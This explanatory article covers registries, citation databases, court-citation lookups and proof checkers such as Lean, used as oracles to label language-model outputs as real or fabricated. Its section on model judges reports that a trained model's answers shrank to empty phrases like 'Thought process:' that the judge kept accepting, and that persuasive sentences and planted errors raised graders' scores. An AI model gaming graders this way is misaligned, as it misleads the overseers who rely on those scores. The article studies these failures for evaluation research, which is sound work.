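# Registries, citation databases and proof checkers as ground truth for labelling AI model outputs

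## What a deterministic oracle is and how it produces a label

Large language models sometimes name software packages, papers and other things that do not exist. For some kinds of output, a computer program can catch errors by checking the answer against a public record or a fixed set of rules, without a person or a second model reading it. Researchers use such checks to label model outputs as right or wrong, and use the labels to measure how often models err and to train them.

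Installing a Python package is the simplest case. Suppose a programmer asks a model how to extract the text from a web page, and the answer includes the command `pip install beautifulsoup4`. This command makes pip, Python's installer, download whatever package has that name in PyPI, the public index of Python packages. To check whether the package exists, a program takes the name from the command and requests its entry from PyPI's server. PyPI's *Index API* documentation shows a successful reply as status code 200 ("OK") with a list of the package's downloadable files. If nobody has registered the name, the server returns 404 ("not found"). The program records "exists" for the first reply and "absent" for the second.

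A procedure of this kind is called an oracle. It is separate from the model and returns a verdict on something the model wrote. A label is that verdict attached to all or part of an output. PyPI (for Python) and npm (for JavaScript) are package registries, public indexes from which an installer fetches software by name. A fabrication is a package, reference, legal provision or identifier that a model names but that did not exist at the time. Researchers more often use the term hallucination, which also covers false statements about real things. In *LLM Ghostbusters*, Spracklen, Koushanfar and colleagues (2026) use an oracle to mark each package reference in a model's code as valid or hallucinated, then train the model to repeat the valid names and avoid the others. Their concern is security, because an attacker can publish malware under an invented name and wait for someone to install it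 on the model's advice, a practice known as slopsquatting.

The word "oracle" comes from software testing, where someone has to decide whether a program's output is correct. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* (Barr, Harman and colleagues, 2015) traces the term "test oracle" to Howden's *Theoretical and Empirical Studies of Program Testing* (1978). In a 1981 passage quoted in Michael Bolton's *Oracles Are About Problems, Not Correctness* (DevelopSense, 2015), Howden described an oracle as an external mechanism for checking output. His examples included hand-calculated values and tables, and a package registry is a table in this sense.

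Barr and colleagues also define "ground truth" exactly, as an imaginary oracle that gives the right answer for every input. Outside trivial cases, nobody has access to one. In work on language models, the phrase usually just means the labels that researchers have decided to treat as right.

### From output to label in four steps

Systems that label outputs this way extract the checkable item from the model's text, normalise it into the form the records use, query the oracle, and map the response to a label. Many errors can arise in the first two steps, before the query. In *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code*, Hillah, Richard and Hasnaoui (2026) call the problem conceptually simple: parse the import statements, drop names that belong to Python's standard library, query the registry, and flag any name that fails to resolve.

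Extraction can miss package names or pick up text that isn't a package name. In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, a study of the package names that five recent models invent, Churilov (2026) uses a text pattern to find `pip install` commands and keeps only the first name after each command. If a model lists a real package first and an invented one second, the invented one is missed. The pattern also misses packages in requirements files and commands for other installers, such as uv and yarn. False matches can occur because model answers contain many template placeholders and fragments of file paths that fit a pattern for package names.

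Normalisation converts different spellings of a package name to a single form, so `Python_Dateutil` and `python-dateutil` count as the same package. The rule, given in the Python Packaging User Guide's *Names and normalization*, puts the name in lower case and replaces every run of hyphens, underscores and full stops with a single hyphen. PyPI's server does equivalent matching automatically, but a program that compares names with a downloaded list has to apply the rule itself, or it will report a real package as missing. The rule doesn't remove separators, so `beautiful-soup4` and `beautifulsoup4` remain different names.

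A harder mismatch is between the name that code imports and the name that the installer fetches. The image-processing library OpenCV is `cv2` in an import statement and `opencv-python` on PyPI. Hillah and colleagues ran six models on 189 ordinary programming tasks, which produced 1,134 pieces of code. The only imports that failed to resolve were `cv2` and `dateutil`, whose package is `python-dateutil`. When the researchers' program used a table of fifteen such aliases, it found no invented packages on those tasks. Without the table, every import it labelled a hallucination on those tasks would have been correct.

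Applying an alias table to every name creates the opposite error, accepting a wrong install command. `import cv2` is correct, but `pip install cv2` would install whatever somebody had registered under that name. Churilov therefore accepts a name as an alias only if it never appears as an install target, so the extraction step has to record whether each name was imported or installed.

Earlier versions of the same study compared names with static lists and marked 3,445 distinct names as invented. Before sending any new queries to a registry, Churilov re-examined these names and found that 981 of them, more than a quarter, were extraction noise, strings that no registry would accept as a name, or import names of real packages.

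Citations and formal proofs also need preparation before they can be checked. A program that checks citations has to split each reference into title, authors and year, and its designer has to decide how much difference in spelling still counts as a match. A program that checks formal proofs has to separate the code from the surrounding prose and supply the library version the proof needs, because a good proof can fail with the wrong version.

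### Exists, absent and unknown

The last step turns the response into a label. Churilov maps 200 to "exists", 404 to "absent", and everything else to "unknown", such as a timeout, a server error, or a refusal because the program has sent too many requests.

Suppose a researcher looks up 1,000 names, of which 920 return 200, 50 return 404 and 30 time out. With only two labels, the researcher has to count the 30 timeouts either as absent, which gives a fabrication rate of 8 percent, or as existing, which gives 5 percent. The difference comes entirely from the network. A third label for failed lookups lets the researcher report 50 fabrications among 970 settled names, or 5.2 percent, and state separately that 30 lookups failed.

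Hillah and colleagues treat failed lookups differently when labelling test data and when running their detector. For the test data, they count a package as real if the lookup returns an HTTP error, so they may miss a fabricated package but never label a real one as fabricated. Their detector puts names it could not reach in a separate category, with an initial probability of 0.5 that the name is a hallucination, compared with 0.98 for a 404. They did not measure the 0.98 but estimated it from how registries work, leaving a little room for mishaps such as a newly registered name that does not yet resolve in every region.

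Barr and colleagues define a test oracle as a partial function, which returns true or false for the inputs on which it is defined and nothing for the rest. This leaves room for the third label, "unknown", which applies to the remaining inputs.

A name can end as unknown even without network trouble. Churilov made 14,821 requests without meeting a rate limit or a server error, and 21 names still ended as unknown. The label depends on whether a package existed when the model named it, and the records don't always show this. For example, PyPI had removed some malicious packages, and no creation dates for them survived. Churilov labelled a name "absent" only if two lookup methods agreed that it was missing, in two rounds at least twelve hours apart, rather than after a single 404.

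### What a match and a miss establish

Barr and colleagues define two properties that determine what can be concluded from an oracle's label. An oracle is sound if every item it accepts is good according to the imaginary ground truth, and complete if it accepts every good item. An unsound oracle labels some fabricated, malicious or incorrect items as good, while an incomplete one labels some real or correct items as absent or wrong. They note that, in general, a test oracle cannot be both sound and complete.

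Soundness is enough to conclude from a match that an item exists, but concluding from a miss that it does not exist requires completeness. A complete record holds every real item in a form the query will find. The share of real items a record holds is its coverage. A bibliographic database, a searchable record of published works such as Crossref or OpenAlex, returns the same empty result for an invented paper and for a real book chapter that nobody has indexed. Likewise, a name missing from a package registry is not necessarily invented, since it may be an import alias or belong to a package that a company keeps on its own servers.

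A single instance proves the claim "this package exists", but a failed search leaves it open unless the search covered everything. Software testing usually follows the opposite logic, with failure as the informative outcome, because it tests a claim about every case, like "all swans are white". Bolton cites Dijkstra's remark that testing can show the presence of errors but never their absence, and compares a passing test to one more white swan, which does not rule out a black one.

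Proof checking works the same way. A proof assistant, such as Lean, is software in which people or models write mathematical statements and proofs as code. Its kernel, a small core program, checks each proof against the rules of logic. If the kernel accepts a proof, the statement holds as the code expresses it. A rejection shows only that this particular text is not a valid proof. The statement may still be true, as when a model writes a faulty proof that there are infinitely many primes. Refuting a statement requires an accepted proof of its negation.

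A match is strong evidence that a name exists, but of little else. A 200 response doesn't show who registered the name or why. It also reflects the registry on the day of the lookup, and somebody may have registered the package after the model made up the name. Churilov therefore compares each package's creation time with the time of the model's answer, and counts the name as a fabrication if the package was registered later.

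### Repeatable is not the same as correct

An oracle is deterministic if it gives the same verdict for the same input and the same state of its records. Two researchers who query the same snapshot, a copy of the records at a stated time, will get identical labels. Human raters may label the same output differently, and a model judge, a language model that grades another model's outputs, may change its grade on a second run. A live registry changes over time, so lookups in May and November can disagree without either being faulty. Churilov logs every response with its status code, the time and a digital fingerprint of its content, so that a reader can trace what each label was based on.

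A deterministic oracle's label can still be wrong. A lookup of `cv2` that returns 404 today will return 404 on every repetition against the same records, and a program without an alias table will label correct code a fabrication every time. Barr and colleagues also describe probabilistic oracles. If one of these is right more than half the time on each item, repeating the query can raise confidence as high as one likes. Repetition doesn't help with a deterministic oracle, because it makes the same mistakes on the same items in every run. The static lists in the early versions of Churilov's study were perfectly repeatable, but live checks and a correction for import names later lowered every model's measured rate by about a fifth.

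An oracle can look flawless just because researchers scored it against itself. In the experiment by Hillah and colleagues, a detector that flags every name missing from PyPI reaches a precision and recall of 1.000 because the ground-truth labels came from the same lookup. The researchers acknowledge this and don't treat the score as evidence of quality.

In *LLM-Based Test Oracles*, Mughal and Bilal (2026) review 83 studies in which language models write test oracles or act as them. They distinguish the mechanism that computes a verdict from the authority behind it, meaning whatever one would point to if somebody challenged the verdict. Determinism is a property of the mechanism. How far a label deserves trust depends on the authority, which they present as a conceptual claim and not as a measurement. For example, a program can search for a package and for a paper with the same few lines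 of code and get equally repeatable answers, but the package search consults the index from which pip installs, while the paper search consults a partial record that may omit real papers.

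## Which domains offer a deterministic check

Spracklen and colleagues list four domains with deterministic ground truth: package registries, bibliographic databases, API specifications (published descriptions of the requests that a piece of software accepts) and formal systems such as Lean. Checks in all four give repeatable results, but a "not found" result is much stronger evidence in some domains than in others because the sources used for checking relate to the facts in different ways.

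A defining registry, such as PyPI, creates the facts it records. An index, such as a library catalogue, describes things that exist independently of it. A computed check, such as a compiler or a proof checker, applies rules to produce each result instead of looking it up in a list of answers.

### Registries that define the fact

One request to PyPI returns the name of every registered project, along with a serial number that marks the state of the registry. A researcher can save both and check any number of names against that snapshot. A name missing from the snapshot was not installable from PyPI at that moment.

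The verdict applies only to the registry that the program queried. According to npm's *registry* documentation, npm uses the public registry by default, but users can point it at any compatible one, including their own. They can also choose a registry for each package scope, such as `@acme` in `@acme/billing`. That package may therefore be missing from the public registry but available to Acme's employees from the company's server. Spracklen and colleagues acknowledge the same limit in their own oracle, which may mislabel packages distributed outside PyPI.

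A DOI, or digital object identifier, is a permanent identifier used mostly for scholarly publications, and it exists only once a registration agency has recorded it. Wass (2024), in *Falsehoods Programmers believe about DOIs*, warns that a string can look exactly like a DOI without being one, sometimes because a publisher printed it but never registered it. The only sure test is to submit the string to the DOI system's resolver, which redirects a registered DOI to the item's web page. A "DOI Not Found" error can mean that the DOI does not exist or that the request was badly formatted (DOI Foundation, *Handling of Resolution Errors in the DOI System*). A delay in registration could also cause the error, because the "success" message a publisher sees after submitting a record means only that the record has joined a queue (Crossref, *Verify your registration*).

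Looking up a valid DOI with the wrong registration agency also fails. DOI Foundation's *The Community* describes twelve agencies, of which Crossref is the largest, with about 180 million records and more than 90 percent of all DOI usage. Crossref's database holds only the DOIs registered through Crossref. In the Crossref forum thread *Known working DOI gives "resource not found" in Crossref API*, LDegoursacLBL reported that the DOI of a 2023 preprint worked in a browser but failed in Crossref's lookup. A reply explained that another agency, DataCite, had registered it. A program can find the right agency for a given DOI with a separate query listed in Crossref's *REST API* documentation.

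A match does not guarantee that the DOI belongs to a publication. One agency registers DOIs for films and television programmes, and another registers them for performers and fictional characters. Wass gives the DOI of the film *Megalopolis* as an example. If a model attached that DOI to an invented journal article, the DOI would still resolve.

Trial and vulnerability numbers can be checked the same way. ClinicalTrials.gov, which the US National Library of Medicine runs, gives each registered trial a number consisting of "NCT" followed by eight digits. The CVE Program, an international scheme for naming software flaws, issues numbers such as CVE-2021-44228, which identifies a flaw in the logging library Log4j. If the issuing body has no record of a number, the number is almost certainly wrong. The trial or flaw may still be real, because researchers can register a trial elsewhere and many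 flaws never receive a CVE number.

An API specification defines which requests the provider supports. Crossref's documentation, for instance, lists addresses for querying works, journals, members, funders and a few other types of record, but none for authors. If a model writes a request to `/authors`, a program can compare it with the list and label it absent. The program needs the specification for the right version, and some services also accept undocumented requests.

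### Indexes of things that exist independently

A published paper can exist without a record in any database. OpenAlex, a free catalogue of scholarly work, holds about 329 million records. According to its *Works Overview*, OpenAlex builds them from an older Microsoft catalogue, Crossref, DataCite, the medical database PubMed and many repositories. It starts from individual copies of a work. If a copy has an identifier already in OpenAlex, such as a DOI, OpenAlex adds the copy to the existing record. Otherwise it looks for an approximate match on title and authors, and creates a new record if it finds none. This process can give one paper two records, and it misses any paper that none of the sources hold.

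Indexes of the same literature vary widely in size. An older comparison by OpenAlex lists 389 million works for Google Scholar, 263 million for OpenAlex, 166 million for Crossref and 92 million for Web of Science's core collection. None of these services is the authority on what counts as a published work, and because their coverage differs, a reference missing from one may well be in another.

*CheckIfExist* (Abbonato, 2026), a tool for checking references, retrieves three candidates from Crossref and scores how closely each resembles the reference. If the best score is below 70 out of 100, or the details conflict, it also queries Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex. It reports that the reference exists if the resulting score is above 50. The procedure is deterministic, but the cut-off of 50 is a choice, and a higher one would label more references as absent. Package lookups need no such cut-off,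 because a normalised name either matches exactly or doesn't.

Crossref is a defining registry for its own DOIs, so a lookup settles whether a DOI is one of them. For published papers in general, it is one incomplete index among several, so when a program searches it by title alone, finding no match is only weak evidence that no such paper exists.

Court decisions also exist independently of any database. Lissner (2024) announced a citation lookup for CourtListener, a free collection of US case law, after a lawyer submitted a brief with cases that ChatGPT had invented. The collection covered nearly ten million citations then and covers 18.1 million now, according to the *Citation Lookup and Verification API* documentation from Free Law Project, the organisation behind CourtListener. A user can submit about fifty pages of text, and the program extracts each citation's volume, reporter (the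 series that printed the decision) and page. For example, "576 U.S. 644" leads to *Obergefell v. Hodges*, the Supreme Court's decision on same-sex marriage.

The lookup returns code 400 when the cited reporter is not in the system, as with "33 Umbrella 422". Free Law Project analysed more than 50 million citations to build its list of reporters and believes the list is complete for American case law, so this code is strong evidence of an error. Code 404 means that the citation has a valid form but CourtListener could not find it, which happens both with invented cases and with real decisions missing from the collection. Code 300 marks ambiguous citations. For example, "1 H. 150" could refer to reporters from Ohio, Hawaii or New York, and two of them have a case at that page.

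CourtListener's lookup does not cover statutes, so checking them requires an official register. Some registers partly define the law. For example, an EU regulation enters into force only after it appears in the EU's Official Journal. Other registers compile laws that are already valid, as the US Code does by arranging acts of Congress by subject. If a cited section is missing from the Code's current edition, a model may have invented it, but Congress may also have repealed it, renumbered it, or passed it too recently for the Code to include it.

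Catalogues of genes and chemicals combine names defined by a committee with things that exist in nature. The HUGO Gene Nomenclature Committee, which approves a symbol for each human gene, changed MARCH1 to MARCHF1 because spreadsheets kept converting the old symbol to a date. A program that searches only current symbols would mark MARCH1 as absent, although the gene is real and older papers use that name. PubChem, the US government's chemical database, covers many millions of compounds, but a chemist can make one that nobody has deposited there.

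### Procedures that compute the verdict

Compilers and type checkers test code against the rules of a programming language. Suppose a model writes `json.parse(text)` in Python, using the JavaScript name for the function that Python calls `json.loads`. Python can compile the line because its grammar is correct, but a type checker such as mypy reports that the `json` module has no `parse`. Both results are right because the two programs check different things. A rejection applies only to that code under that version of the language and its libraries, so the task may still be easy to solve with different code.

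A test suite runs a program on chosen inputs and compares the results with expected ones. Mughal and Bilal give the example of a function that identifies leap years. If the suite contains only 2023 and 2024, a program that only checks whether the year is divisible by four will pass. A test for 1900 exposes the error, since century years are leap years only if they are divisible by 400.

The effect is visible in the coding benchmarks that Spracklen and colleagues used. MBPP is a set of short Python problems, and MBPP+ adds tests for unusual inputs. Before any further training, the smaller of their two models scored 74.1 percent on MBPP and 65.1 percent on MBPP+. A correct program can also fail because the test is wrong. Mughal and Bilal point out that tests which record what existing code does will carry over its bugs, so a corrected program would fail them. A test suite is deterministic only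 if its results don't depend on the clock, the network or random numbers.

Lean can reject a faulty proof of a true statement. For example, a + b = b + a for any two natural numbers. A model might output the one-word proof `rfl`, which works when both sides reduce to the same expression by calculation. Lean rejects this proof because a and b have no particular values to calculate with. It accepts `Nat.add_comm a b`, which cites a theorem from Lean's library.

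The table starts with domains that have defining registries, followed by those with indexes and then those with computed checks. Statutes come between the first two groups because a register of statutes can be either a defining registry or an index.

| Domain | Question answered | Who maintains the record | What a miss can mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python and JavaScript packages | Can the installer fetch a package with this name? | PyPI; npm | Invented name, import alias, or package hosted elsewhere |
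| DOIs | Has any agency registered this DOI? | Twelve registration agencies | Invented or miscopied DOI, or registration not yet complete |
| Clinical trial numbers | Has the registry issued this number? | US National Library of Medicine, for NCT numbers | Invented or mistyped number |
| Vulnerability numbers | Is there a public entry for this number? | CVE Program | Invented or mistyped number, or one reserved but not yet published |
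| API requests | Does the specification include this request? | The software's provider | Invented request, undocumented feature, or wrong version |
| Statutes | Does the official text contain this provision? | Government or parliamentary offices | Invented, repealed, renumbered or very recent provision |
| Scholarly works | Does any record match this reference? | OpenAlex, Crossref, Semantic Scholar | Invented work, badly copied reference, or real work not indexed |
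| US court decisions | Does this citation lead to a decision? | Free Law Project | Invented case, wrong citation, or real case not collected |
| Genes and chemicals | Does the catalogue contain this name or structure? | HUGO Gene Nomenclature Committee; PubChem | Invented item, outdated name, or real item not catalogued |
| Program code | Does it compile, pass the type checker or pass the tests? | Developers of the language; authors of the tests | Faulty code, faulty test, or wrong version |
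| Formal proofs | Does this proof establish this formal statement? | Developers of Lean and its libraries | Faulty proof or wrong version; the statement may be true |

### What lies outside

Only some questions about a legal case have a deterministic check. *Large Legal Fictions* (Dahl, Magesh and colleagues, 2024) tested four models on fourteen kinds of question about US federal cases. The researchers could compare answers with a record for nine of them, such as whether the case exists, which court decided it and who wrote the majority opinion. The other five, such as the factual background and the central holding (the legal principle the case establishes), had no recorded answer.

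For those five, Dahl and colleagues asked each model the same question twice, with some randomness in its answers, and used GPT-4 to judge whether the two answers contradicted each other. A contradiction means at least one answer is wrong, but consistent answers may both be wrong, so the method gives only a minimum error rate. It also depends on a model judge, which a deterministic oracle is meant to avoid.

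A deterministic lookup can still return a human judgement. One study tested whether models knew if two cases agree, using Shepard's Citations, a commercial service whose editors read the cases and classify how later decisions treat earlier ones. The study removed the ambiguous classifications and reduced the rest to "agree" or "disagree".

*Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, by Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, divides faulty legal citations into five types. A database lookup can identify a case that doesn't exist or a citation that leads to a case with a different name. Detecting wrong page references, inexact quotations and misrepresented rulings requires the text of the decision. A simple search of the text can settle whether a quotation is exact. Checking a page reference is nearly as mechanical, but free databases often lack the official page numbers.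 Checking whether a ruling supports a lawyer's argument is harder, because somebody has to interpret the ruling.

Spracklen and colleagues exclude open-ended factual claims from their method because verifying them automatically is an unsolved problem. The claim "Food prices were the main cause of the French Revolution" contains no identifier to look up, and historians who accept all the same records can disagree about it. The method also can't handle an error spread across a whole clause, because it needs each error to occupy its own stretch of text, as a package name does.

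Deterministic checks also can't establish quality, relevance or intent. A PyPI lookup doesn't show whether a package is well written, whether it suits the user's task, or why somebody registered it. Researchers can sometimes check a related fact instead. For example, PyPI records when each file was uploaded, so a program can flag packages that first appeared in the last week. But most new packages are harmless, and an attacker can wait until a malicious package is old enough to avoid the flag.

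## Three views of what an oracle's label is worth

Researchers largely agree on how these checks work but disagree about how much the labels are worth. Some think labels should come from a checker wherever one exists, because model judges and human raters are slower and easier to fool. Others think a label depends on the oracle's records as well as on the model, so nobody can interpret an error rate without knowing what those records contained. A third group accepts the labels but thinks existence and formal validity are only a small part of being right. Some researchers hold more than one of these views.

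### Use a checker wherever one exists

Wei makes the most general argument for checkers in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*. The "law" is that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it. Wei considers a task verifiable when everyone agrees on what a good solution is, a check takes seconds, many checks can run at once, and the verdict closely tracks the quality of the solution. A package lookup is fast, easy to repeat millions of times, and rarely a matter of opinion. It is less clear that its verdict tracks quality, and most objections to oracle labels concern that condition.

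Spracklen and colleagues compare looking up package names in a registry with other ways of correcting a model. Training on human feedback requires expensive annotation and handles rare failures poorly. Having a model criticise its own answers needs fewer annotators but assumes that the model can recognise its mistakes, which it can't do when it is confident about an invented name. A registry lookup gives the same result however confident the model was. Their own training method needs no human annotation because it uses only the model's own output and labels from the lookup.

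The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes a "trust bottleneck" in mathematics: no mathematician can personally verify every result, so most take much of the literature on trust. Slides on Lean's website argue that claims "should not be taken on faith or authority", and that anyone can build on a proof once a machine has checked it.

Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, gives the example of a proof that 3 is odd. A number n is odd if there is a whole number k such that n = 2k + 1. If someone offers k = 2 as the proof, Lean's kernel calculates 2 × 2 + 1 = 5 and rejects it (k = 1 would have worked). An eloquent explanation around the proof doesn't change the result. De Moura writes in *Lean*, "You only need to trust the small kernel", and Lean has several independent kernels for anyone who doubts one of them.

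AI can write code faster than people can carefully review it, which makes the argument more pressing. De Moura (2026), in *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?*, cites a 100,000-line compiler that AI agents at Anthropic wrote in two weeks for under $20,000. De Moura complains that, for AI-written software in general, "no one is formally verifying the result".

### What model judges accept

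Part of the case for checkers is that the alternatives make serious mistakes. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, found one by accident while training a model with another model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, as the judge. The judge saw each question with its reference answer and only had to decide whether the trained model's response matched that answer. During training, the responses shrank to phrases such as "Solution" or "Thought process:", with no answer after them, and the judge kept marking them correct.

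The researchers then tested a range of judges on five sets of questions with ten empty responses, including a blank space, a colon, and the word "Solution" in four languages. On questions from mixed subjects, Llama 3 70B accepted these responses 66.2 percent of the time on average, Qwen2.5-72B 51.4 percent and GPT-4o 10.4 percent. OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 4 accepted fewer than 1 percent, although o1 accepted "Thought process:" 10.8 percent of the time on a different set of questions. A program that compares responses with the reference answer "42" always rejects a colon.

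Newer judges vary just as much. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, tested seven open judges on 471 maths problems with fourteen kinds of worthless answer. One small judge, xVerify, accepted each kind on at most 0.4 percent of the problems. A judge that other researchers had built from a DeepSeek model accepted a lone opening brace on 63 percent, while the DeepSeek model itself accepted it on 13 percent. Yet the derived judge was more accurate on an ordinary test, scoring 97.9 percent against 93.3 percent. A judge's accuracy on normal answers is therefore a poor guide to how often it accepts worthless ones.

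Wrong answers that look right are a more realistic test of a judge than a brace. Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues (2026), in *QEDBENCH*, had five models write proofs for 272 university-level problems. They recruited 48 experts to grade the more than 1,300 proofs and compared the experts' grades with those of seven model judges. GPT-5.2 Pro, which they rate as the strongest judge, passed 38.0 percent of the proofs that the experts had failed. The most lenient judge, Llama 4 Maverick, passed 74.8 percent.

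Overall pass rates can hide these errors because wrong acceptances and wrong rejections largely cancel out in the total. DeepSeek-V3 passed 39.6 percent of the flawed proofs and failed 12.3 percent of the good ones, which is about 128 wrong acceptances and 83 wrong rejections per 1,000 proofs. Its overall pass rate was still 72.2 percent, close to the experts' 67.7 percent.

More detailed marking instructions didn't help. When Gonzalez and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 Pro a stricter marking scheme, the correlation between its scores and the experts' fell from 0.69 to 0.67. *RealMath-Eval* (2026), which compares model judges with expert markers, suggests one reason. Its judges were generous when a solution followed a plausible route or reached the right final answer. In two of the cases it describes, the judge correctly identified the student's main error and still gave too many marks.

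Persuasive wording also raises scores, though only slightly. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Can You Trick the Grader?*, added persuasive sentences to incorrect maths solutions and had fourteen judges score them from 0 to 5. The most effective technique was to tell the judge that it had approved similar reasoning before. On one set of competition problems, this raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's average score from 3.88 to 4.19, an 8 percent increase that was among the largest in the study. Flattery had a weaker effect, adding 1.2 percent on average in the cases where it worked. The starting score is arguably the bigger concern, since 3.88 out of 5 is high for wrong solutions, even on a scale that allows partial credit.

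Most of these judges are old, and newer ones may be stricter, but someone has to test each one to find out. A judge that passes one set of trick answers may also fail on another.

### What people prefer

Human raters are the traditional alternative, but their work takes a lot of time. The experts who graded proofs for Gonzalez and colleagues spent more than 1,000 hours, or roughly 45 minutes per proof.

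Ordinary users can also reward the appearance of evidence. *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) collected 12,652 votes from people who compared two answers from models with web search. Users tended to prefer answers with more citations. In a sample of about 800 conversations, a model classified whether each cited page supported the claim attached to it. Supporting citations were associated with a higher chance of winning the vote, with a coefficient of 0.285 in the paper's statistical model, but so were irrelevant citations, with a coefficient of 0.273. This correlation doesn't prove that the irrelevant citations won the votes, and it relies on a model's judgment of which citations were irrelevant.

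Researchers who compare answers about scientific literature seem to be more careful. On *SciArena* (2025), a similar platform for such questions, users clearly preferred relevant and correctly attributed citations. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) analysed 12,249 of the platform's comparisons, made by 102 researchers who could open the cited sources. Other things being equal, these researchers favoured answers that drew on a wider range of sources but had fewer citations overall. Four model judges, which could not open the sources, gave the range of sources three to four times as much weight as the researchers did.

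People sometimes prefer an answer with a planted error to a more accurate one. For *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), researchers took pairs of similar answers and planted one to three wrong names, numbers or dates in one answer of each pair. Excluding ties, three annotators preferred the more accurate answer 76.83 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance.

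*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence on persuasion. Participants answered 30 questions about science, logic and probability, each with two possible answers, then discussed five of them with a model. Some models had instructions to always argue for the right answer, and others to always argue for the wrong one. When participants weren't told whether their final answers were correct, the always-wrong model persuaded them 48 percent of the time and the always-right model 38 percent. When they learned the correct answer after each conversation, those figures were 21 percent and 67 percent.

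The questions were deliberately hard. An earlier group had got only 47 percent of them right, slightly worse than guessing, so participants had little knowledge to set against the model's arguments. Experts working in their own field should do better. Still, supporters of checkers can point out that prompt feedback from a reliable source helped people tell good advice from bad, and an oracle provides that kind of feedback. Jones and colleagues add that many domains lack it.

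All this is a good reason to prefer a checker to a judge or a rater when both could answer the same question, but it doesn't show that the checker's labels are right.

### An error rate also depends on the oracle

*Citation Grounding Measures the Oracle* (Ovcharov, 2026) shows that an incomplete database can make a model's real citations look invented. The paper examines a measure of the share of legal provisions cited by a model that appear in a database built from Ukrainian court decisions. Ovcharov sees the appeal of this method, which needs neither annotators nor reference answers. But when Ovcharov checked the same 400 answers against two versions of the database made about ten weeks apart, the share of citations that appeared to be invented fell from 15–21 percent to about 1 percent or less, because the later version was far more complete.

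A provision can be missing from such a database because it was invented or repealed, or because it is real but no court decision in the database cites it. A count of misses therefore includes both the model's mistakes and gaps in the records, and the labels don't show which is which.

The gaps can also distort comparisons between models. Suppose two models each cite 100 provisions, all of them real. One cites only articles that courts cite every day, and the database contains 98 of them. The other cites more specialised articles, and the database contains 80. Their measured error rates are 2 percent and 20 percent, although neither invented a provision. Someone relying on these figures would choose the model with the narrower knowledge of the law.

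Scores are distorted in the opposite direction when a model can search the documents the oracle was built from. Almost everything the model finds is in the oracle, so the model scores well whether or not it uses the law correctly. Ovcharov left one such system out of the main comparison for this reason.

Repeatability, which people who favour checkers often cite as an advantage, requires keeping the old records. A routine update overwrote the earlier version of Ovcharov's database, so nobody can now repeat the original measurement.

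On this view, "2 percent of citations were absent" is an incomplete result, because readers need the database's date and coverage to interpret it. A more complete result would be "2 percent were absent from a snapshot of 1 June, which contained 95 percent of a separate sample of real provisions". Estimating coverage takes extra work because it requires a list of real items from another source. Ovcharov had a separate register of legislation for this, but not every field has one.

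Ovcharov supports keeping these checks. When a database is nearly complete, a provision missing from it is a useful sign of fabrication, and somebody can investigate each case. But Ovcharov rejects reporting the share of misses as a model's hallucination rate, or ranking models by it.

The objection is strongest for indexes such as OpenAlex and CourtListener. For a defining registry such as PyPI, the main thing to report is the date, and for a formal proof it is the versions of Lean and its library.

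### Existence and validity are not enough

Even a complete and current database of laws would not show that a model had cited the right law. Ovcharov makes this point too, and proposes scoring each citation on three properties: whether the provision exists (E), whether it is relevant to the question (R), and whether it was in force on the relevant date (T). Each is 1 or 0, and the citation's score is

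E × (R + T) / 2.

An invented provision scores 0 whatever its relevance and date scores. A real and relevant provision that parliament has repealed scores 1 × (1 + 0) / 2 = 0.5. A plain existence check can't detect the repeal if the database still lists the provision. Ovcharov defined the relevance and date scores but never calculated them, and now argues that any useful differences between models must be found in those scores.

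Scoring relevance is more complicated than a lookup. Ovcharov counts a provision as relevant if courts cited it in cases similar to the user's question, and uses a language model to decide which cases are similar. Similarly, a paper can be real but not support the sentence that cites it, and a proof can be valid but prove a different statement from the one the user had in mind. Finding either error requires a person or model to understand what the text means.

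In *CiteAudit*, Shi, Sun and colleagues (2026) add a model judge to a citation check. They argue that matching references against databases is too brittle, because real reference lists are full of odd formatting and small errors. Their system extracts the details of each reference, searches the web and scholarly databases for it, and passes the evidence to a model for a final decision. To test it, they assembled 9,442 references, 2,967 of them fake, and checked the labels by hand.

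The system counts a reference as real only if its title, authors, identifier, venue and year all agree with the evidence, with some allowance for differences between preprints and published versions. A reference to a genuine paper is therefore labelled "fake" if it lists the wrong authors. That suits an editor who wants every reference to be accurate, but it puts careless copying in the same category as invention. The system also doesn't check whether the cited work supports the claim, although the paper's subtitle begins "You Cited It, But Did You Read It?"

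Supporters of model judges can also point out that many answers cannot be checked by lookup. Only 19.3 percent of the requests that Miroyan and colleagues collected were simple factual questions. The rest asked for analysis, recommendations, explanations and other things that no registry lists. Even in mathematics, where Lean could in principle check every proof, Gonzalez and colleagues note that translating problems into formal language takes so much labour that it limits the size of test sets.

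Some weaknesses of model judges can be fixed. Zhao and colleagues took 20,000 opening sentences from model answers, such as "To solve the problem, we need to find…", and labelled them all as wrong. They trained judges on these and 160,000 ordinary examples, after which the judges accepted almost no empty answers on most question sets. On one set, the larger judge still accepted a lone comma 5.1 percent of the time. The smaller judge's agreement with human graders was 0.90, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, so the training had not made it reject good answers indiscriminately. Leniency towards subtly flawed proofs looks harder to fix, since stricter instructions made little difference to GPT-5.2 Pro.

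The two methods can work in sequence, where a lookup removes items that don't exist and a judge or a person assesses the rest. Ovcharov's formula has this structure because it multiplies by E, so apparent relevance can't make up for a citation being invented. This order guards against accepting invented items, but if the lookup wrongly rejects a real one, it never reaches the judge.

### Probabilities in place of yes or no

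Hillah and colleagues would keep the package lookup but have the detector report a probability instead of a yes-or-no flag. They call the flag "the wrong primitive" because the people and programs that use it need different trade-offs between risk and interruption. A bank may want to keep any suspicious package out of its software, while a student may prefer an occasional risk to constant interruptions. With a probability, each can choose the level at which to act.

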